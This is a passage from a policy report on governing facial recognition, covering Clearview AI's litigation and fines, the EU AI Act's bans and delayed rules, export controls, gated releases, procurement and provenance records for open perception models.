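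The lawyers therefore agreed that if Clearview went public or were sold, the class would receive the equivalent of a 23 percent stake, worth about $51.75 million at that valuation. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17 percent of revenue since the settlement's final approval. The settlement placed no new limits on the business, and none of the eight original class representatives accepted it.

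Two members of the class objected, with support from a bipartisan group of states. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports the states' view that a deal that didn't stop Clearview from using the data was inherently unfair. The objectors also complained that victims would profit from the growth of the practice they had sued over. That is a serious objection if the aim is to limit surveillance, but less so if the aim is compensation, because the alternative to the deal was probably a bankrupt company and little or no money for the class.

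On July 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit threw out the settlement because nobody had negotiated solely for people outside Illinois, California, New York and Virginia. They would have received one share each, compared with ten for people in Illinois and five for those in the other three states. The judges saw no inherent problem with the payment in shares or the lack of an injunction. They thought Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model voluntarily, and noted that the objectors had not identified any statute that its current practices clearly violated. The case went back to the lower court.

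### Fines in Europe

European regulators rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total €95.7 million. The regulators also ordered Clearview to stop processing their residents' data or delete it.

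There is no public record of Clearview paying any of these fines. The company is based in the United States, where courts generally don't collect fines for foreign governments. In *60 miliard tváří*, the Czech journalist Vlačihová describes the case as a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR that is going badly so far. The EU has since banned the untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases, but the ban alone doesn't ensure that an American company will pay its fines.

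Britain's fine against Clearview has been in the courts for more than four years. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, fined the company about £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice over its use of UK residents' pictures. In October 2023 a first tribunal held that Clearview's processing fell outside the GDPR because its customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose activities the tribunal considered beyond the law's scope.

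ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) announced the reversal in October 2025. The GDPR covers some companies abroad if their processing relates to monitoring the behavior of people in the territory. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) held that this includes a company whose processing relates to monitoring by someone else, such as its customers. The Upper Tribunal sent the question of whether the fine was justified back to the first tribunal.

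Clearview then appealed on jurisdiction, and the Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for October 19 to 21, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that the charity Privacy International argues that serving foreign police doesn't earn Clearview an exemption. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports Clearview's reply that its technology doesn't monitor behavior and that a deletion order could end its business. The claim about its business may be partly a negotiating position. But scraped photographs rarely show where people live, so Clearview might have to search its whole collection to find the British faces, or delete many other faces too.

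### Clearview's government business in 2026

Public agencies are still using Clearview. Police at Nashville's airport have had it since May 2020 (Pipitone, *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*). Kimery (2026) found in the bureau's records that the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs was using it months before a public notice sought six accounts for missing-person investigations (*Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*). Cushing and Masnick's site Techdirt lists Clearview among the companies that US immigration authorities pay for surveillance technology.

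Investment in Clearview and its government contracts "dried up" during the litigation, according to a court memo quoted in Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*. By September 2026, though, Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, Clearview was testing a tool that uses a face match to search for the person's possible addresses, employers, associates and social media accounts. The company is not yet known to have deployed the tool.

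The table separates what courts and regulators ordered from what is known to have changed.

| Measure | What it demanded or promised | Known effect by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACLU settlement, 2022 | No database access for private parties without BIPA compliance | Only government agencies and their contractors are customers |
| Class settlement, approved in 2025 | 23 percent stake or 17 percent of revenue | Vacated; the company says it had begun setting revenue aside |
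| EU fines, 2022 to 2024 | €95.7 million and orders to stop or delete | No known payment or deletion |
| UK fine, 2022 | About £7.5 million and an enforcement notice | Four years of litigation over jurisdiction |
| New state privacy laws | Rights for residents over their biometric data | Clearview extended its opt-out to some states and left others |

The Seventh Circuit notes that Clearview widened its opt-out program or stopped doing business in a state when a new law required it. An opt-out helps only people who know about the company and ask to be removed, but it takes some faces out of police searches.

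### How these cases compare with license suits

| | License suit | BIPA suit | FTC order | GDPR order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can bring it | Licensor or copyright owner | People whose faces a company scanned | The FTC | A national regulator |
| What they must prove | A copyright or an agreement, and a breach | Collection without notice and written release, mainly in Illinois | Deceptive or unfair conduct | Unlawful use of personal data within the law's territorial scope |
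| Remedy | Damages that are hard to calculate, or an injunction | Fixed sums and injunctions | Deletion, monitoring, fines for later breaches | Fines and orders to stop or delete |
| Government users | Mostly protected by immunity | Not covered | Not covered | European public bodies covered |
| Foreign companies | Hard to sue | Covered if the conduct is mainly in Illinois | Covered if they harm US consumers | Covered in principle, but fines are hard to collect |

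The biggest difference is who can bring the case. BIPA lets the person in a photograph sue for a set amount of damages without proving a loss, and thousands of such claims together can pay for lawyers.

The FTC's deletion orders suit trained networks better than damages do, but its usual argument, deception, is hard to apply to research datasets. Everalbum broke promises to its own users, whereas a vendor that trains on MS1MV3 has promised nothing to the people in the pictures. The FTC would have to argue that the vendor's practice was unfair, which is harder than proving deception. The agency would have an easier case if a vendor advertised that it respected every dataset's license but secretly trained on research-only photographs, because the advertisement itself could be treated as deceptive. The license would then matter even if the licensor couldn't have won a lawsuit of its own or wouldn't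 have brought one.

EU privacy law can also apply to the police. In 2021 Sweden's data protection regulator fined the national police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview, under the national law that applies the EU's privacy rules for police, which are separate from the GDPR. Neither BIPA nor the FTC's consumer protection powers apply to US police departments. The Nashville airport police began using Clearview in the same month that the company promised a court it would drop its private customers, and they could keep using it throughout all of these cases.

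## Rules aimed at deployers and exporters

Illinois's biometric law and the FTC do not regulate police forces, but a legislature can directly limit what police may do with any model, regardless of its source. It can also regulate companies that export surveillance technology. Both kinds of rule must account for the fact that harmless and repressive systems often contain the same model.

### One detector, three uses

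Export officials call a product dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. For perception models, a wider definition is more useful, covering any model that can serve both harmless and repressive purposes.

A person detector is a network that draws a box around everyone in a picture. A carmaker, a shop and a security agency can all use the same weights. The carmaker runs the detector on a front camera, and the car brakes when a box is in its path. The shop runs it on a door camera and counts a visitor whenever a box crosses the threshold. The security agency runs it on cameras above a square during a protest, cuts out each box and passes the faces to a recognition network. The three uses differ in the code that handles the boxes, the position of the camera and who receives the results.

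A developer can't make a person detector useless for monitoring protests without making it unsafe in cars, because a detector that fails in dense crowds is dangerous at a busy crossing. A research-only license would stop carmakers and shops from using the detector, if they comply. A clause against surveillance would leave it unclear whether a shop could count its customers, or a city could count marchers to prevent a crush.

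European law already regulates the three uses differently. Vehicle safety rules govern the brakes, and a counter that identifies nobody faces few rules specific to AI. European law bans live matching of protesters' faces for the police, with narrow exceptions. The separation is imperfect because if the agency only counts marchers, or follows one of them by the color of a jacket, it may not be processing biometric data, and the rules on biometric identification wouldn't apply.

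### Which instrument repairs which condition

A license restriction has an effect only if it covers the use, still applies downstream, and binds the deployer, if violations are detected and acted on, and if no comparable substitute is available. Public rules can help when some of these conditions are not met.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it can repair | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
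| Gated release | People who apply for the files | Legal force, detection | At the first leaked copy |
| EU AI Act | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | Coverage, legal force, substitutes | Military and national security uses |
| Export controls | Anyone who sends controlled technology abroad | Substitutes, for buyers who need foreign suppliers | Public downloads |
| Procurement conditions and permits | The deployer and its vendor | Legal force, detection | Agencies that borrow someone else's system |
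| Provenance records | Companies that build or sell the product | Survival downstream, detection | False or missing records |

The big advantage of a law on use is that it applies regardless of which model is deployed. A police force that replaces InsightFace's network with AuraFace is no longer bound by InsightFace's terms, but a ban on live face recognition covers both networks. It also covers a product that a vendor trained entirely on its own photographs.

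### Gated release

In a gated release, people have to apply before they can download a model or dataset. On Hugging Face, for example, a publisher can require users to log in, share contact details and accept the terms, and can approve requests automatically or one at a time. Unlike an ordinary download page, this makes users clearly agree to the terms and gives the publisher a list of people to contact, which Duke did not have when it withdrew its footage.

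Dataset publishers have a poor record of screening applicants. MegaFace's check took a minute, and IBM checked applicants for Diversity in Faces by hand but still approved a contractor who was evaluating a commercial product. A publisher can confirm that an applicant works for a university more easily than it can find out how the applicant will use the data.

Gating also gets weaker as more people get access. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week a copy was circulating as a torrent. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 1 percent chance of leaking the files. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. With 300, roughly the number of groups that worked with MegaFace, it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Gating therefore suits a sensitive dataset that a few laboratories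 need much better than a general person detector that thousands of developers want.

### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by their use. Its bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and the 2026 changes did not postpone them. Two of the bans matter most for face recognition.

One ban concerns scraping, the automated collection of pictures from websites. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* breaks it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

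1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose or uses it.
2. The system creates or expands a face recognition database.
3. It does so by untargeted scraping, without a focus on particular people.
4. The pictures come from the internet or from security cameras.

The ban describes Clearview AI's business almost exactly. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission reads it as not covering face databases used only to train or test AI, so it doesn't apply to MS-Celeb-1M. That dataset's creators could scrape celebrity photographs to train networks again without breaching the ban, though privacy and copyright law would still apply.

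The ban has gaps even for companies like Clearview. It covers creating or expanding a database, but the Future of Privacy Forum doubts that it prevents police from using an existing one. It is also unclear whether European police may search a database built abroad. The EU's separate data protection rules for police probably close much of this gap, because they allow biometric processing only where it is strictly necessary.

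The other ban covers "real-time" remote biometric identification by police in public places, such as live face recognition on a street. The Act allows it only to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent a serious and imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. The country must have passed a law permitting it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. Police can't use it to catch a shoplifter or to look for possible criminals at a busy festival, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*.

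Another ban covers systems that infer race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data. *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices* exempts labeling or filtering lawfully acquired image datasets, so a researcher can still sort faces by skin color to check whether a training set is varied enough.

Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined, so a police force may face much smaller fines than its vendor.

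In March 2025 Hungary's parliament restricted Pride events and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended banned gatherings. Rights groups argued that this violated the AI Act. Whether it did depends partly on whether the searches count as "real-time", and comparing photographs days later may not. The Act also has rules for later searches, including a ban on untargeted searches with no link to a crime, but these rules aren't in force yet.

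### The postponed rules

That part covers high-risk systems, which the Act permits under conditions. They include remote biometric identification. Providers, the companies or bodies that develop a system and supply it or put it to use under their own name, must manage its risks, document it and have it assessed before use. Deployers must, among other things, have trained staff oversee it. When police use face recognition after the event to search for a particular suspect, they need approval from a court or another authority within 48 hours at the latest. They don't need approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time from facts directly linked to the crime. This exception probably covers a search using a still from a burglary.

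These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date for this list to December 2, 2027, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

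The delay also gives vendors longer to put systems on the market under the old rules. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit of a face search product before the deadline, it may keep selling that product afterwards without new certification, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Vendors regularly retrain their networks, and it isn't obvious whether retraining counts as a significant change. The 2024 text at least gave systems meant for public authorities a final deadline of August 2030.

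Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels mostly gave itself more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who wants strict limits on face recognition could object to the same delay for the opposite reason.

### Whether a use restriction costs the open-source exemption

The Act exempts open-source developers from some duties. A developer who adds a ban on surveillance might lose this exemption, depending on the restriction and the kind of model.

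The clearest guidance concerns general-purpose models, such as large language models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a license as open source only if anyone may access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Research-only and non-commercial terms fail this test. InsightFace's arrangement, which is free for academics and paid for companies, also fails, and the guidelines class it as a way of making money from the model.

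The position on behavioral-use restrictions is less clear. One paragraph allows almost no limits on use beyond requiring credit and similar license terms for copies. Another accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" where a use would seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights. Those terms must be proportionate and based on objective criteria that don't unfairly target categories of users. A clause against live face recognition of crowds would probably meet these conditions. A clause against all law enforcement use is more doubtful, because it would also stop police from blurring bystanders' faces in a video.

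The European Commission also allows publishers of gated models to check applicants' identities, but they may not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin, and may process applicants' personal data only for the model's security. A publisher that refused everyone from a country with a repressive police force might therefore lose the exemption.

The extra obligations for a developer are modest. It would have to write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It has to publish a summary of its training data and respect copyright whichever license it chooses.

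These guidelines don't apply directly to a face recognition network, because it does one narrow job. The relevant provision is the EU AI Act's general open-source exemption. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that this exemption excludes systems that someone supplies or uses as high-risk or for a banned purpose, so an MIT license doesn't exempt a police face search system from the Act.

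The license affects how much help a system's builder gets from its suppliers. Under the amended rules reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access that the system's provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A vendor could therefore insist on documentation if it buys InsightFace's network, but not if it downloads AuraFace.

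The same rules give a developer's prohibition a definite but limited effect. Someone who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original developer normally has to help with the paperwork. A developer that has clearly prohibited this conversion doesn't have to help. The prohibition doesn't prevent the conversion, but whoever goes ahead has to document someone else's system without the developer's help.

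### Export controls

An export control requires a company to get a government license before sending certain technology abroad. Such controls could in principle leave a foreign police force without a substitute, if only a few countries make the technology and they all restrict it.

The US Commerce Department came close to controlling a perception model in January 2020, with a rule on software that analyzes satellite and aerial images. Exporters needed a license for every destination except Canada. But the rule covered only software designed to train a certain kind of neural network for this task, and only if it had all of these features:

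- a graphical interface in which users mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle
- a step that evens out the examples' scale, color and rotation
- training of the network on those examples
- detection of the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern

The rule did not cover products without the graphical interface. The department issued it under a temporary category that lapses after a year unless renewed, and renewed it more than once. The narrow wording spared ordinary mapping companies, but it also means that the rule does not cover street cameras or face recognition.

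US export controls also generally exclude software that is publicly available without restrictions on redistribution, so an engineer abroad can download YOLOv8 without anyone applying for an export license. But a model whose terms forbid redistribution may not count as published, so it could remain subject to export law when the same model under an MIT license would not.

The United States has also restricted particular buyers. In October 2019 it put Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii and others on its Entity List over the repression of Uighurs, so suppliers needed a license to send them American technology. This probably made advanced chips and some commercial software harder to get. The restriction didn't stop the companies from using public research code, and SenseTime still went public in Hong Kong in December 2021.

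The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation controls exports of "cyber-surveillance" items based on their end use. These items are specially designed for covert surveillance of people by collecting or analyzing data from information and telecommunication systems. Even if an item isn't on the EU's control list, an exporter needs authorization once its government warns that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that discovers such a purpose through its own checks must notify the government, which then decides whether to require authorization.

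This rule is promising for dual-use models because the same detector could be exported freely to a carmaker but need a license for a secret police force. However, the words "specially designed" and "covert" limit its reach. Under 2024 Commission guidance, face recognition for analyzing stored video can qualify, but not automatically, because the technology has many other uses. The rule also came too late for some known sales. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that the French company now called Idemia had supplied face recognition to Shanghai's police in 2015. Little public information exists about how often governments have used the new power to refuse face recognition exports.

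China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. A Chinese vendor would need permission to install a listed model on a foreign ministry's servers, but a network already on Hugging Face would stay available.

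The AI Act's bans apply only to systems supplied or used in the EU, so they don't stop a European company from selling a foreign police force a system that European police could not lawfully use. Only the dual-use regulation might stop the sale.

### Procurement conditions and permits

When a public body buys a surveillance system, it can require the vendor to disclose the training data, pass an accuracy test and give auditors access. Unlike a licensor, it has a contract with the vendor, a reason to check that the vendor complies, and payment it can withhold if the vendor doesn't.

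A British case shows why a police force might need these conditions. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police over live face recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. It also found that the force had never properly checked the software for racial or sexual bias. The vendor had kept details of its training data confidential, which the court thought understandable, but this did not excuse the police from their legal duty to check. That duty gives a force a reason to ask where a model's data came from, which no dataset license had done. South Wales Police later resumed live face recognition under revised rules.

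A permit controls the use of a system after someone has bought or built it. Oakland, California, requires its departments to get city council approval for surveillance technology, including technology they acquire for free. This matters for open-weight models because a police programmer can download one without a purchase order.

Both tools fail when an agency uses someone else's system. San Francisco and Austin restricted their police forces' use of face recognition, but the Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in both cities had asked other agencies to run searches for them. A year later, it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network despite a city law limiting face recognition to particular investigations. A good permit rule therefore has to cover results officers get from others as well as equipment they own.

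Conditions also work better if buyers can enforce them later. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying funding, procurement and renewal to regular reports on outcomes. The paper is about AI for development, but the idea suits police systems. A contract could depend on a public log of deployments like the Metropolitan Police's, and a force that stopped publishing its log would lose its renewal.

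### Records of data and weights

A provenance record lists each dataset and set of weights used to make a product, where the developer got it, and under which license. The software industry calls this a bill of materials, and two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models and datasets. If a product uses a face recognition network trained on MS1MV3, a complete record would name that dataset and its source, MS-Celeb-1M, and would include Microsoft's terms for MS-Celeb-1M and the fact that Microsoft withdrew it in 2019.

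The record can include a hash, a short code computed from a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing one of a network's 65 million weights changes the hash completely, so an inspector can confirm that a police server runs exactly the network the vendor declared. But the hash of a fine-tuned network doesn't show which network the developer started from, so an inspector has to rely on the developer's records for that.

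Most developers document little about their models, and few models on Hugging Face even list their training data. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the platform's 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found that how thoroughly a card covered safety varied by developer and had almost no relationship to the model's popularity. Market demand alone evidently doesn't produce good records, which is an argument for requiring them.

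From December 2027, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to document where their training data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of the collection. A vendor would have to record, for example, that a photograph started out as a holiday picture on Flickr. Regulators can demand this documentation but the public can't, and police systems go into a restricted section of the EU's register. A photographer would therefore still have no easy way to find out whether a system was trained on their pictures.

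A record doesn't forbid anything by itself. It gives a procurement officer or regulator something to check, and makes a lie easier to prove.

### Clauses or statutes

People who worry about the misuse of open models disagree about how much effort to spend on license terms.

McDuff and colleagues want standardized clauses and tools that track who adopts them and who obeys them. They fear that without tracking, violations will grow and people will become cynical about the licenses. They take the use of their license generator as a sign that developers want such terms, and note that the wording of existing licenses overlaps considerably. Each license from the generator has its own identifier and records the template version, which would help a tracking tool. They also note that PEReN, a French government body that supports digital regulators, prefers open models whose licenses rule out unethical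 uses.

*Current Model Cards* proposes something similar, with a standard safety card, a standard acceptable use policy, and a license that makes the policy binding. Only 106 of the 500 models had a use policy, and a policy can conflict with a model's license. Alibaba has published a use policy for its Qwen models, but their model cards and licenses don't mention it, and most of the models are licensed under Apache 2.0, which permits any use. A user who accepts that license could reasonably argue that it overrides the policy.

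Henderson and Lemley would prefer that legislators ban harmful uses, because they think private terms are weak and deter safety researchers. Another objection, in principle, is that a private company that uses a clause to decide what the police may do is making a choice that voters would normally expect their representatives to make.

The two camps disagree more about what would happen with better tools than about what licenses achieve today. Tracking adoption is feasible because licenses are public, but compliance is much harder to track for surveillance because police servers and vendors' private code don't appear on GitHub. The tools would mostly find careless developers and miss the deployers that matter most.

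Statutes have weaknesses too. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are 16 months late, and governments can exempt their own police from the rules they write. Garcia and Katirai point out that the Act exempts military applications, so it does not stop armies from using kinds of emotion recognition that are illegal for civilians. Where a legislature won't act, a license clause may be the only restriction, even if it is weak.

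Statutes can also use private terms. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that make sexual images of real people without consent. Even if a system wasn't designed for that purpose, its provider is liable when such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union lists usage restrictions, filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards, but these safeguards must demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the harm. A similar rule for face recognition would give developers a legal reason to write restrictions and check whether they work. It would be hard to apply to a person detector, which could foreseeably be used in cars, in shops and at protests.

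The concern that these rules would hinder research is easier to address than the others. A license or statute can exempt audits, as the NeurIPS code does for withdrawn datasets, so that academics can test a police system for bias without first consulting a lawyer.

### One police force and a foreign model

Suppose a programmer at a police force in an EU city downloads an open-weight face recognition model in spring 2027. A laboratory outside the EU trained it on scraped celebrity photographs. The force first wants to compare stills from shop cameras with its arrest photographs, and later to check faces at the railway station against a watchlist in real time.

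| Instrument | The download | Searching arrest photographs | Live watchlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated release | May stop it, unless a copy is available elsewhere | No effect after the download | No effect after the download |
| Scraping ban | No | No, because the force took the photographs itself | Only if the force scrapes pictures for the watchlist |
| Live identification ban | No | No | Yes, apart from the listed exceptions |
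| High-risk rules | No | Adds duties from December 2027 | Adds duties from December 2027 |
| Export controls | Probably not, because the file is public | No | No |
| Procurement conditions | No, because nobody buys anything | No | Only if the force buys cameras or software for it |
| Local permit that covers free software | No | Yes, if the city refuses | Yes, if the city refuses |
| Provenance records | No | Reveal the origin of the data | Reveal the origin of the data |

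Until December 2027, the main limit on the arrest photograph search is the EU's data protection law for police, which requires strict necessity. After that, the force must document training data it never saw, because building the system for its own use made it the provider. If the laboratory's page describes the data only as "public", the force may be unable to complete the documentation. It could ask the laboratory for details, train a replacement or buy a documented product. It could also delay the problem by using the 2030 deadline for older systems, if that still applies.

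These duties would probably push the force toward a commercial vendor without ending the searches. In the earlier example, the force paid $3,000 once to switch to another free network, while a commercial product cost it about $30,000 a year. The documentation duty could lead the force to buy the product instead of switching networks.

For the live watchlist, by contrast, the choice of model doesn't matter. Whatever network it uses, the force can't look for shoplifters at the station. It can look for a murder suspect if national law allows it and a judge or independent authority approves.

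If the same programmer worked for a police force in a country without such laws, most rows of the table would be empty. The laboratory could refuse the application and its government could restrict the export, but neither would matter once the weights were public.
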